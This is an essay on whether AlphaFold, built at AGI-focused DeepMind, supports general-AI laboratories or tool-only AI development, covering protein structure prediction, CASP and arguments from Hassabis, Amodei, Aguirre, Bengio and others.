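# Does AlphaFold vindicate general-AI laboratories over tool-only development?

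## What AlphaFold is and what the dispute is about

AlphaFold is a series of computer programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The programs cannot converse, write code or play chess. DeepMind, the London laboratory that developed them, was founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. People who want governments to stop AGI cite AlphaFold as evidence that science can have the benefits of AI without AGI. Defenders of laboratories like DeepMind reply that a laboratory trying to build AGI made AlphaFold. Neither side disputes the other's facts, but they disagree about what those facts imply.

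### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and a gene determines their order. The chain folds, sometimes within milliseconds, into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does in the body. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, explains that drug companies care about this shape because chemical reactions take place in small pockets of the folded molecule, and a substance that binds to the right pocket can disable or speed up a biological process.

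Reading a protein's sequence is now routine, but measuring its shape is slow and expensive. In X-ray crystallography, the standard method for decades, researchers get millions of copies of a protein to form a crystal, fire X-rays at it and infer the shape from the diffraction pattern. Kahn cites an estimate of about 12 months and $120,000 for a single structure. When DeepMind announced its main result in *AlphaFold* (2020), biologists had catalogued about 180 million protein sequences but measured only about 170,000 structures, roughly one for every thousand sequences.

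The hope of calculating the shape instead goes back to the chemist Christian Anfinsen. As Durrani recounts in a 2024 history for Chemistry World, Anfinsen unfolded a cattle protein called ribonuclease, let it refold, and found that it always returned to its original shape. He concluded that the sequence alone determines the shape. If so, a good enough calculation could find the shape without a crystal. But the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take up 10^300 conformations, so a computer that checked them one at a time would need longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold almost at once, so they cannot be trying conformations at random, and a program that learned the regularities linking sequence to shape could skip most of the search too.

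Journalists and scientists call predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid chain "the protein folding problem", which is slightly loose. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the name famous, predicts only the final shape. How the chain folds into that shape is a separate question. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it through the AlphaFold years, describes the prediction as a static snapshot in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

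### The archive, the contest and the score

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive where structural biologists deposit the structures they measure. Hassabis describes its contents as the painstaking work of thirty to forty years, and nearly all of that work happened before DeepMind took an interest in proteins.

The computational biologist John Moult told Durrani that when he entered the field, he was shocked at how hard it was to know which prediction methods worked. In 1994 he and Krzysztof Fidelis started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test that runs every two years. The organisers ask experimentalists for protein structures that they have measured, or are about to measure, and have not yet published. Teams receive only the sequences, for around 100 proteins, and submit predicted shapes, which independent scientists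 compare with the measured ones. About 100 teams from more than 20 countries took part in 2020. Since the answers are not public while the contest runs, a team cannot tune its program to them.

CASP's main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. It is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that the prediction places within a threshold distance of their measured position. Moult treats a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) explains that above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as the expected errors in laboratory measurements, or reflect other shapes that part of the protein could just as easily adopt.

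AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of its targets in 2020, and CASP's organisers declared the problem "largely solved for single proteins". But many proteins work in groups or switch between several shapes as they work, and Moult still counted both problems as open in 2026.

### A short chronology

- **2016.** In March, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, in Seoul. Soon afterwards DeepMind sets up a team of about half a dozen people to work on proteins.
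- **2018.** The first AlphaFold enters CASP13, the thirteenth round of the contest, and finishes first.
- **2020.** AlphaFold 2 enters CASP14. The organisers announce the results on 30 November.
- **2021.** DeepMind publishes its detailed methods in July, a date that ICR's *Reflecting on DeepMind’s AlphaFold artificial intelligence success* (2021) records (the ICR is Britain's Institute of Cancer Research). It also opens a free database of some 350,000 predicted structures, which covers almost all human proteins. A year later it adds about 200 million more.
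- **2024.** In May DeepMind presents AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules such as DNA and potential drugs. In October Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, share half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The other half goes to David Baker of the University of Washington, for designing new proteins.

By late 2025 the number of proteins with a predicted structure had passed 240 million, according to Fortune (2025).

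DeepMind's announcement of November 2020 refers to four years of work, which implies a 2016 start, and Kahn also gives 2016. In an interview for Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis said that the project began "roughly the day after" the return from Seoul. (He also spoke of five or six years' work before CASP14, which does not fit a 2016 start and is probably a loose recollection.) Some press accounts give a later date. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, from August 2026, dates the start to 2018, the year outsiders first saw the program at CASP. The date has some bearing on the dispute because a 2016 start puts the protein project directly after AlphaGo, and DeepMind's defenders rely on that sequence.

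### Tools, general systems and the laboratories that build them

A narrow system is built for a single task or domain and cannot work outside it. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023; current text March 2025), the physicist Aguirre lists AlphaFold as an example. He contrasts narrow systems with general-purpose ones, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can do tasks that nobody specifically trained them for.

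Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Aguirre sets a higher bar for "full" AGI, which would match or beat top human experts at essentially every cognitive task, something no single person can do. He breaks AGI into autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at the task in hand), and sees the danger in systems that are high in all three.

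He uses "Tool AI" for systems that stay outside that overlap and under human control. The category is wider than narrow AI, since it can include a system that answers questions on any subject very well but takes no action of its own, or a closely supervised general assistant at human level. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a prominent campaigner against AGI, divides the field the same way. The summary of his 2025 talk in Web Summit's *The 95% AI* lists AlphaFold and self-driving cars among the controllable tools that have one or two of the three properties.

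A tool-only regime is any set of laws or norms that lets people develop narrow systems but stops them from developing general, autonomous ones. All the proposals for such a regime would allow AlphaFold, but they differ on how to treat systems that fall between the two, and on whether to restrict a system's abilities, the computing power that goes into it, or something else.

It is less clear whether DeepMind would be legal. A general-AI laboratory is an organisation whose stated aim is to build AGI, even if much of its staff works on something else. Aguirre says DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were founded for that purpose. In 2020 DeepMind employed more than 1,000 people, and its protein team had grown to about 20. The company also had a division for scientific applications, which looked for problems, such as protein structure, whose solution opens up further branches of research. DeepMind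 calls these root node problems.

The dispute concerns a narrow product from a general-AI laboratory. A rule about products would apply to AlphaFold differently than a rule about laboratories would, and people arguing about the case often switch between the two.

### The argument and the rejoinder

People who argue for doing without general AI cite AlphaFold as among the most useful things AI has done for science. Hassabis says over three million researchers use its database, yet it cannot plan, act in the world or understand anything but molecules. On this argument, the dangers of AGI come from properties that AlphaFold lacks, so society can apparently have the benefits without the risk. Aguirre argues more generally that physics and medicine already have physicists and medical researchers, who need better instruments. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that Tegmark told an audience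 that year that tool AI could deliver an inspiring future while AGI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

The rejoinder is about where AlphaFold came from. Kahn quotes Hassabis describing DeepMind's early goal as "to solve intelligence, and then use it to solve everything else". DeepMind worked on games because they were an efficient place to develop general-purpose learning methods. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that the win in Seoul showed him the technology was ready for science, and that DeepMind started with protein folding. According to the rejoinder, if someone had forbidden DeepMind to pursue AGI in 2010, advocates of tools would have no AlphaFold to point to. Hassabis also writes that DeepMind's scientific models are "highly specialized", and that goals such as limitless clean energy will need general systems that can find connections between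 fields. This claim about the future does not depend on how AlphaFold came about.

### Three things "vindicates" can mean

To say that AlphaFold vindicates general-AI laboratories is to make at least one of these claims:

1. *Historical:* a general-AI laboratory made AlphaFold.
2. *Causal:* without such a laboratory, nobody would have made it, or not so soon.
3. *Practical:* such laboratories should therefore be free to carry on.

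The historical claim depends only on the record, which supports it. Even Aguirre, who wants to stop AGI, describes AlphaFold as DeepMind's and DeepMind as founded to build AGI. People can disagree about how to share the credit. CASP's organisers called the 2020 result a win for DeepMind and also "a triumph for team science", after decades of contributions from other groups. But crediting those groups too doesn't make the historical claim false.

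Assessing the causal claim requires estimating what other groups would have achieved, and by when, if no general-AI laboratory had worked on proteins. Suppose, for illustration, that a university group would have reached the same accuracy two years later. DeepMind's contribution would then be two years of earlier access, which is worth a good deal to biologists but much less than the whole of AlphaFold. The claim would be far stronger if the delay were twenty years.

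DeepMind had an AGI programme, but it also had a rich parent company, specialised chips and many skilled engineers. If we imagine that DeepMind had never existed, we remove all of these at once. If AlphaFold's success was mostly due to the money and the engineers, a laboratory with the same resources and a purely scientific remit might have done as well, and the ambition to build AGI would deserve little of the credit. To vindicate *general-AI* laboratories, the causal claim therefore needs evidence about which of DeepMind's features mattered.

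The practical claim needs all of this and more. Its defender has to show that AlphaFold is a fair sample of what general-AI laboratories will produce, rather than an unusually lucky case, and that no other arrangement, such as a well-funded public institute, could supply similar tools in future. They also have to weigh the benefits against the risks of AGI itself, and AlphaFold provides very little evidence about those risks because it only predicts molecular structures. Aguirre grants that some cures will take longer to arrive without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but he still thinks the delay is worth accepting. Someone with his view of the risks could fully accept the causal claim and still reject the practical one.

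The practical conclusion could also be right for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold. If Hassabis is correct that the next breakthroughs require general systems, that is a reason to build them regardless of who first solved protein structure prediction, but AlphaFold would then not be what vindicates the laboratories. If the causal claim is false, the laboratories' defenders lose one argument, but it doesn't follow that the laboratories should close. The case for a ban would still have to rest on the dangers of AGI.

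## The case that AlphaFold vindicates general-AI laboratories

Hassabis's plan for DeepMind was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The laboratory would first build a system that can learn almost anything, then apply it to science. On this plan, nobody has to choose between AGI and cures for disease, because the laboratory intends to use AGI to find the cures. Defenders of general-AI laboratories treat AlphaFold as an early result of the second step.

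This mission seems to be older than AlphaFold 2, rather than invented after its success. On the day CASP announced the 2020 results, Kahn described the formula as something Hassabis had "once said". In his Nobel lecture slides, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis gives building AGI as the reason for founding DeepMind, and he repeats the formula almost word for word in Lichtenberg's *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (2026).

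Hassabis was also thinking about proteins before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, he heard about Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington. Players with no training in biology earn points for folding proteins into plausible shapes, and in some cases they have beaten folding algorithms.

DeepMind then spent its first years on games. It specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and games allow practically unlimited attempts and give an unambiguous score. On the night of 13 March 2016, when AlphaGo had already won its match against Lee Sedol with one game left to play, a documentary crew filmed Hassabis walking through Seoul with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team. "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," Hassabis said. "I thought we could do that before, but now we definitely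 can do it."

The footage is unusually good evidence of motive. It predates AlphaFold 2's success by more than four years, so hindsight can't have influenced it. It's weaker evidence that Hassabis was right about why DeepMind could succeed, since the team's first attempt to reuse AlphaGo's method on proteins failed. His words also suggest that the match raised his confidence in an idea he already had.

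### The premises

Put together from statements like these, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind to build AGI, and they intended to use it for science. *(Historical)*
2. DeepMind took up proteins when it did because its work on games had convinced Hassabis that AI was ready for scientific problems. *(Historical)*
3. The pursuit of AGI gave DeepMind things that AlphaFold needed, such as learning methods and a staff of strong generalists. *(Causal)*
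4. Without a laboratory of this kind, a tool as good as AlphaFold 2 would have arrived much later or not at all. *(Causal)*
5. General-AI laboratories will go on producing scientific tools of comparable value. *(Predictive)*
6. The largest breakthroughs still to come will need general systems, because specialised tools can't deliver them. *(Predictive)*

Proponents conclude that a tool-only regime that closed these laboratories, or barred them from pursuing general AI, would deprive society of both future tools like AlphaFold and discoveries that no such tool could make.

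The historical premises are well supported. The causal premises are easy to confuse, but someone could accept that the pursuit of AGI helped DeepMind and still think it was unnecessary because another group would soon have achieved the same result without it.

Hassabis's slides contain some evidence that other groups were stuck. A graph of the best team's average score at CASP shows little progress in the decade before DeepMind entered, then a rise with the first AlphaFold in 2018 and a much larger one in 2020. We would expect the same pattern whether DeepMind brought something the field lacked or happened to arrive just as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) became good enough for any competent group to use.

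In 2010 no regulator could have known that a company teaching programs to play Atari games would produce the leading tool in structural biology a decade later. If useful by-products of AGI research are hard to predict, a ban on the research will also prevent by-products that nobody can list in advance, and the people who wrote the ban will never find out what they lost. This doesn't show that the losses would be large, but it does mean that advocates of a ban can't estimate them by adding up the tools that already exist.

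### Choosing proteins

DeepMind's leaders say that they chose AlphaFold's problem methodically and that they choose others in the same way. Their claim matters because a lucky success would be weak evidence of what general-AI laboratories will do next.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, told Kahn in 2020 that DeepMind looks for "root node" problems. Hassabis pictures all knowledge as a tree, with these problems near the root. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) adds that after finding the bottlenecks, he narrows them to those where scientists broadly agree that traditional methods will not succeed within the next decade.

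The causal argument depends on DeepMind's successes bringing science forward by years. This is plausible if DeepMind only takes on problems that experts consider ten years away, but that criterion refers to *traditional* methods. Kahn describes academic work that had already applied deep learning to proteins, notably by Jinbo Xu at the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago. A university group using new methods may therefore be able to solve a problem that the old methods can't.

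A root node problem also has to suit the technology. In the *Daedalus* interview, Hassabis and Manyika discuss three features that DeepMind looks for, and the Nobel slides list the same three.

The first is a massive combinatorial space, with far too many possible answers to check one by one. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and Levinthal estimated that a typical protein has 10^300 possible conformations. AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and examined only the lines of play that followed from them. Hassabis describes AlphaFold in similar terms.

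There must also be enough data to learn from, or a simulator that can generate more. Go easily meets this condition, since a computer can apply the rules perfectly, and AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Protein folding only just meets it. Scientists can simulate the physics, but this takes enormous computing power. Folding@home, a project that borrows idle time on volunteers' computers, assembled one of the world's most powerful virtual supercomputers and, in Kahn's account, was still bogged down in searching through permutations. DeepMind therefore depended on the Protein Data Bank, which in Hassabis's words held "just about enough data". A laboratory with the same ambitions and a much smaller archive might well have failed.

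The third requirement is a clear objective, a quantity that the program can maximise or minimise. In Go the objective is to win. For proteins, DeepMind's leaders name two different objectives, either of which a program could score. Hassabis's example for natural systems is free energy. Anfinsen hypothesised that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the most stable one. Kohli instead names atomic-level accuracy, or how closely the predicted shape matches the measured one. Free energy explains why there is usually a right answer to find. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures that biologists had already measured, and for that purpose agreement with the measurements was the more useful target. According to the slides, the target was an average error below one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, because experimentalists had little use for anything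 less accurate.

Finally, a suitable problem is a "root node" if its solution has impact by opening up other lines of research, as AlphaFold has done. Hassabis's slides list research groups that have used AlphaFold to design plastic-digesting enzymes, study antibiotic resistance and work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, a large gateway into the cell's nucleus. DeepMind also built on AlphaFold to make AlphaMissense, which predicts whether swapping one amino acid for another is likely to cause disease.

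Medicines are further off. Lichtenberg reported in February 2026 that Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off that Hassabis runs to develop drugs with AlphaFold, still had its cancer drugs in preclinical testing and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. So the evidence that protein structure was a root node is strong for basic biology, but for medicine most of it has yet to appear.

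None of these tests involves general intelligence, and a biology department could apply all of them. A general-AI laboratory can add breadth. An institute for protein research will study proteins even if another field has a more promising problem. DeepMind regarded its methods as general, so it could choose a problem from across the sciences.

The same search for problems has led DeepMind into several fields. With the Swiss university EPFL, it developed a system that controls the superheated plasma inside a fusion reactor. It has also built weather models and found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation central to most AI. Its materials program, GNoME, proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable.

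This range is the best evidence that such laboratories will keep producing useful tools. Its value is harder to judge. Kohli says GNoME delivered the equivalent of 800 years of scientific progress, but that is DeepMind's own estimate, and he acknowledges that chemists still have to make and test the most promising materials.

### From AlphaGo to general systems

Hassabis set out the link between games and science most fully on 10 March 2026, in an essay for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match. The Nobel slides help explain the link as he sees it. They present finding the best Go move and finding the best molecule as instances of one procedure, in which a program learns a model of the problem from data or simulation and then uses it to guide a search towards an objective. If that's right, DeepMind's years on games were already work on science, and a sponsor who had paid only for protein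 research would have missed the general method.

Some later programs build directly on AlphaGo. In the essay, Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It combines language models with the learning and search algorithms of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and shogi from only the rules. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

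His link to AlphaFold is looser. He writes that AlphaGo, by navigating the vast number of positions in Go, demonstrated AI's potential for understanding the physical world. But AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures rather than by playing against itself. The essay is therefore better evidence that AlphaFold inherited an outlook from AlphaGo than a method. A defender could reasonably say that the outlook mattered a lot, since somebody had to believe the problem was soluble and pay for years of work on it. It's harder to argue that only people who wanted to build AGI could have believed this.

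The essay's other main claim is that specialised models will not be enough for goals such as limitless clean energy or cures for diseases that nobody yet understands. Hassabis wants general systems to help form new hypotheses.

His tests for a suitable problem suggest why this might be so, because they rule out a great deal of science. A question with no large archive of examples and no agreed way to score an answer is a poor fit for a program like AlphaFold, however important the question is. In *Daedalus* Hassabis says that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. He proposes testing a system for this ability by training it only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says that today's systems clearly couldn't. It is difficult to imagine a specialised program doing this, because before Einstein there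 was no dataset of correct theories of gravity to learn from.

Kohli expects future systems to propose their own hypotheses, design experiments and seek the data they need, with people overseeing them. On this view, specialised tools can solve problems that people have already posed and documented, but the rest of science needs a system that can also pose and document the problems. Specialised tools would still have a role, since Hassabis expects general models to use AlphaFold to predict protein structures.

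This is probably the most persuasive version of the case for general systems, but AlphaFold lends it little support because it is a specialised program that succeeded on a problem with data and a way to score answers. The two predictive premises are also in tension. If many root node problems remain that specialised tools can solve, a tool-only regime could still have those benefits, provided someone else would build the tools. If few remain, AlphaFold is a poor guide to what the laboratories will do next. A defender can say that there are plenty of problems of both kinds, but would then need to estimate how many, which neither Hassabis nor Kohli does.

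Hassabis is also less insistent about timing in *Daedalus*, where he says that scientists should think of AI as a tool for the next decade or so. He says it might make them ten or a hundred times more efficient while human experts continue to supply the hypotheses. An advocate of tool-only development could accept nearly all of that, but the two sides mean different things by "tool". Hassabis calls AGI "the ultimate general-purpose tool" on the last substantive slide of his Nobel lecture, whereas Aguirre uses "Tool AI" to exclude full AGI.

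### Amodei's virtual biologist

Among the leaders of other laboratories, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, has given the most detailed account of what general systems could do for biology. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he praises AlphaFold and says that its creators deserved their Nobel Prize. He treats it as a proof of principle, because a learning system solved a problem that decades of careful physical modelling had not. But he also calls AlphaFold "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", and he draws no conclusion from the kind of laboratory that built it.

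Amodei wants AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new techniques. He thinks it is a mistake to see AI in biology as a way to analyse data. A virtual biologist would address a common complaint among biologists, that AI can analyse data but can't produce more of it or improve its quality. AlphaFold needed the Protein Data Bank, which took people decades to fill, and a virtual biologist could in principle help to fill the next such archive.

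Amodei argues that powerful AI would greatly speed up biology. He thinks a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are techniques for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that more talent would produce more discoveries, perhaps ten times as many, and that powerful AI could supply that talent. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He doesn't expect it to go much faster, because cells and animals take time to respond however clever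 the experimenter is. He calls all of this a guess.

Amodei thus gives a mechanism for the claim that the largest breakthroughs need general systems, which Hassabis mostly asserts. But his leading example, CRISPR, was a very different kind of problem from AlphaFold's. Nobody had a database of candidate gene editors, or a score that a program could use to measure its progress. The discovery was that part of a bacterial immune system could serve a completely different purpose. CRISPR would have failed Hassabis's tests for a suitable problem, so AlphaFold's success is little evidence of whether a machine could have found it. The record of general systems in research would be much better evidence.

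One of Amodei's observations also counts against the causal premises. He notes that great discoveries often came from scrappy projects that few people thought promising, and he infers that ingenuity matters more than a massive concentration of resources. If this is also true of protein prediction, it is more plausible that a small academic group could have done what DeepMind did.

Amodei has since written a companion essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". A University of Virginia post, *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), describes the essay's subject as the period in which AI's capabilities outpace the institutions meant to govern them. Amodei evidently doesn't think the benefits settle how to deal with the dangers.

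### Who uses the argument against tool-only proposals

No prominent writer seems to have published the full argument that AlphaFold's origin is a reason to reject tool-only development. Its premises come mainly from laboratory leaders explaining their own work. People who argue directly against restricting general AI tend to give other reasons.

Matthew Barnett comes fairly close to making this case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing that faster AI development would save and improve a great many lives. Guy Raveh commented under the post that most of AI's scientific advances so far seemed to come from biological applications like AlphaFold, while language models had caused most of the problems. In theory, then, society could speed up the biological applications and slow down language models.

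Barnett disagrees. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of work, because medicine depends on the whole economy. He argues that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have filled hospitals with MRI machines, which needed other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that medical research alone would not have created. He also thinks the benefits of general agents are inseparable from their dangers, because their usefulness is what makes them risky.

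If Barnett is right, the tool-only position is seriously weakened, because the safe systems are also the less important ones. But his argument doesn't rely on AlphaFold having come from a general-AI laboratory, and it weakens the case for vindication, since a laboratory deserves less credit for making AlphaFold if AlphaFold matters less.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to laws against superintelligence. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate Shapira hosted, he argued that any such law would have to define superintelligence, and that the definition would probably cover systems people want. His example was an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and compressed a century of progress in some sciences into a decade or less. Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could instead require companies to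 satisfy independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small, as drug makers must now.

Ball's example is a powerful general system that doesn't exist yet. Someone could use AlphaFold's origin to extend his point from products to laboratories, arguing that a law loose enough to cover useful systems might also cover organisations like the DeepMind of 2010, long before they had made anything useful.

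The people who supply most of the premises stand to gain from the conclusion. Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Kohli works for Google, as does James Manyika, a senior vice-president. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) tell the story in the order that suits the argument, from the AGI mission to AlphaGo to proteins. Lichtenberg puts Google's value at $3.9 trillion and reports that its parent company's shares had risen by about 65 per cent by the end of 2025, after the release of general models such as Gemini 3. Amodei acknowledges the problem in his own case. He says Anthropic has said relatively little about AI's benefits partly because companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists, and he thinks spending too long "talking your book" is bad for the soul.

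This is a weak reason to doubt the historical premises, because Hassabis and Kohli know better than outsiders why DeepMind did what it did, and the Seoul footage doesn't rely on anyone's memory. It is a better reason to be cautious about the causal premises, because insiders know their own laboratory's contribution well but know much less about what their rivals were about to do.

Hassabis does not speak as if he simply wants general AI as fast as possible. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes him as saying that, given the choice, he would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold".

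## The reply from advocates of tool-only development

Advocates of tool-only development, like Hassabis, want more things like AlphaFold, but they would put off AGI until someone could show it was safe. Aguirre, who argues their case at length, doesn't discuss where AlphaFold came from.

Aguirre mentions AlphaFold three times in *Keep the Future Human*. He lists it as a narrow system, notes how little computing power it needed, and in an appendix classes it as strong in intelligence but not in generality. He also quotes DeepMind's mission in a footnote, but he doesn't connect it to AlphaFold or say whether AlphaFold's origin is a problem for his position. Anyone who wants a reply has to build it from what he and others say about related questions.

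### Science without AGI

Aguirre believes tools can provide almost everything people hope to get from AI. He points out that society has barely begun to use the systems it already has, and quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind. Webb thought language models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one.

Aguirre adds that some of the most capable systems are narrow and need little computation to train. By his figures, AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. He wants governments to cap computing power, and a cap meant to stop superintelligence could be set far above what AlphaFold needed.

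If some great benefit does require AGI, Aguirre would wait for it, because a late cure is still useful and a catastrophe cannot be undone.

Max Tegmark made a similar argument in a November 2024 talk in Lisbon, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI*. The institute campaigns against AGI. Tegmark is its president and Aguirre runs it, so their views are not independent. On the institute's podcast, Aguirre named AlphaGo and AlphaFold as early narrow tools. In another episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he called for purpose-built tools under human control, backed by legal liability and limits on access.

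*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates safe systems from dangerous ones differently. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and his colleagues are mainly worried about agency, the ability to plan and act in the world in pursuit of goals. They mention making a system narrow as one way to reduce the risk, but the system they propose, Scientist AI, could be very general. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to calculate probabilities and answer questions. The developers would train it to explain what it observes rather than to please people or achieve results.

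Bengio and colleagues think Scientist AI could propose hypotheses and help design experiments without being an agent. In principle, a program that assigns probabilities to rival theories can identify the experiment that would best tell them apart, and people can then decide whether to run it. So Bengio could agree with Hassabis that future breakthroughs need general systems and still oppose building autonomous ones. He and his co-authors don't rule out superintelligence forever, since they hope Scientist AI will help researchers build it more safely.

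### Origin and necessity

Advocates of tool-only development can reply that DeepMind's success with AlphaFold doesn't show that only a general-AI laboratory could have made it. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a particle physics laboratory, because scientists there needed a better way to share documents. It would be strange to conclude that the web would not exist without particle accelerators.

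DeepMind's defenders can answer that AlphaFold's origin is still evidence in favor of general-AI laboratories, even if it isn't proof. About 100 teams entered CASP in 2020, and the one from a general-AI laboratory won, as it had in 2018. If 100 evenly matched teams had entered both rounds, any particular team would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning twice, so DeepMind clearly had some advantage.

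The teams weren't evenly matched, though, and two victories can't separate the effect of DeepMind's ambition from that of Google's money and chips. The victories also don't show how many years behind the other teams were. Academic groups have since built comparable programs, although they had DeepMind's results to guide them. I think the distinction between origin and necessity defeats the claim that *only* a general-AI laboratory could have made AlphaFold, but not the claim that such a laboratory made it sooner.

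### A narrow program solved the problem

Hassabis's plan was to solve intelligence first and everything else afterwards. AlphaFold did not follow that order. DeepMind had not built AGI in 2020, and the program that predicted the protein structures had no general abilities. For this problem, at least, the first step was unnecessary.

Aguirre says developers can probably construct a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and then train a narrow system to do the task better. If he's right, AlphaFold is one application of a method that works for many tasks.

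A defender of the laboratories can reply that the program was narrow but the research behind it may not have been. Aguirre's figure for AlphaFold's computation illustrates the difference. His proposed rules for counting computation leave out trial models that researchers train and then discard. Excluding them may be sensible for regulating a finished system, but it makes the count a poor measure of how much exploration it took to find a model that worked.

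Exploration can also produce systems that are no longer narrow. Aguirre classes AlphaGo as narrow but MuZero as general-purpose. MuZero is a later DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games without being given the rules. A researcher who only wanted a game-playing program to need less help could end up with a system that Aguirre would regulate more strictly.

Some tasks also look narrower than they are. Aguirre's own example is driving, where a car needs extensive knowledge of the world before it is reliable enough to be safe. Predicting protein structures required knowledge only of proteins. Nobody knows how many of the remaining problems in science require broad knowledge, as driving does, and one success isn't enough to tell.

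Scientist AI might help with the problems that are more like driving. But it would be a broad system that reasons about theories, so it needs its own track record, just as AGI does.

### By-products and the space programme

Since 1976 NASA has published a regular catalogue of commercial products that grew out of its work. Supporters of space exploration cite these spin-offs to justify its cost. Sceptics reply that a government that wants better water filters can pay someone to develop them. Aguirre puts the full cost of the Apollo programme at about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, which would be far too much to spend for its by-products alone.

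The sceptics judge a by-product by whether anyone could have obtained it directly at an acceptable cost. Teflon and Velcro existed before Apollo began, so they don't help the space programme's supporters, though people often credit the programme with both. Integrated circuits are a better example. Engineers at two American companies had invented them by 1959, but the circuits were expensive and had few customers. Apollo's guidance computer required a great many, which gave manufacturers a reason to improve production. A government could have subsidised chips without going to the Moon, but it might not have thought to, or might have lost patience.

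The ambition to build AGI could have helped AlphaFold in a similar way, by sustaining spending that no sponsor of protein research would have approved. But Apollo needed small computers to reach the Moon, whereas DeepMind didn't need protein structures to reach AGI. DeepMind set up a dedicated team to work on them, and it's easier to imagine that team at another well-funded institution than to imagine Apollo without a computer.

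Critics of AGI also think its developers are risking everyone's lives, whereas Apollo risked taxpayers' money. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent.

Suppose, much more cautiously, that general-AI laboratories together add one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, without counting future generations. To offset that loss in lives alone, the laboratories' work would have to save at least 80 million people. If someone else would have built the same tool later, only the lives it saved before then count.

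Defenders of general-AI laboratories can dispute the one percentage point and argue that DeepMind's early work on games and proteins put hardly anyone in danger. But if most of the danger comes from later stages of the programme, society could stop before those stages and keep AlphaFold.

### Reusing the method

Even if only DeepMind could have made AlphaFold in 2020, scientists may not need general-AI laboratories in future. DeepMind published AlphaFold's methods in 2021, and scientists can go on using them whatever happens to the company. A group that wants to adapt them to another kind of molecule doesn't have to repeat DeepMind's earlier work on Go.

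Advocates of tool-only development could reuse methods from general-AI research as well as AlphaFold itself. Aguirre suggests that developers with a fixed computing budget might spend half of it on training a general model and the rest on making that model excellent at a small range of tasks. He expects such a system to be superhuman in its speciality and to have nearly human general ability to fall back on. Developers could build it without continuing the race to AGI.

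Reusing a method may be harder than it sounds, as DeepMind found when AlphaGo's method failed on proteins. If each major problem needs a new design, a published method is only a starting point, and people who can invent new designs are more valuable.

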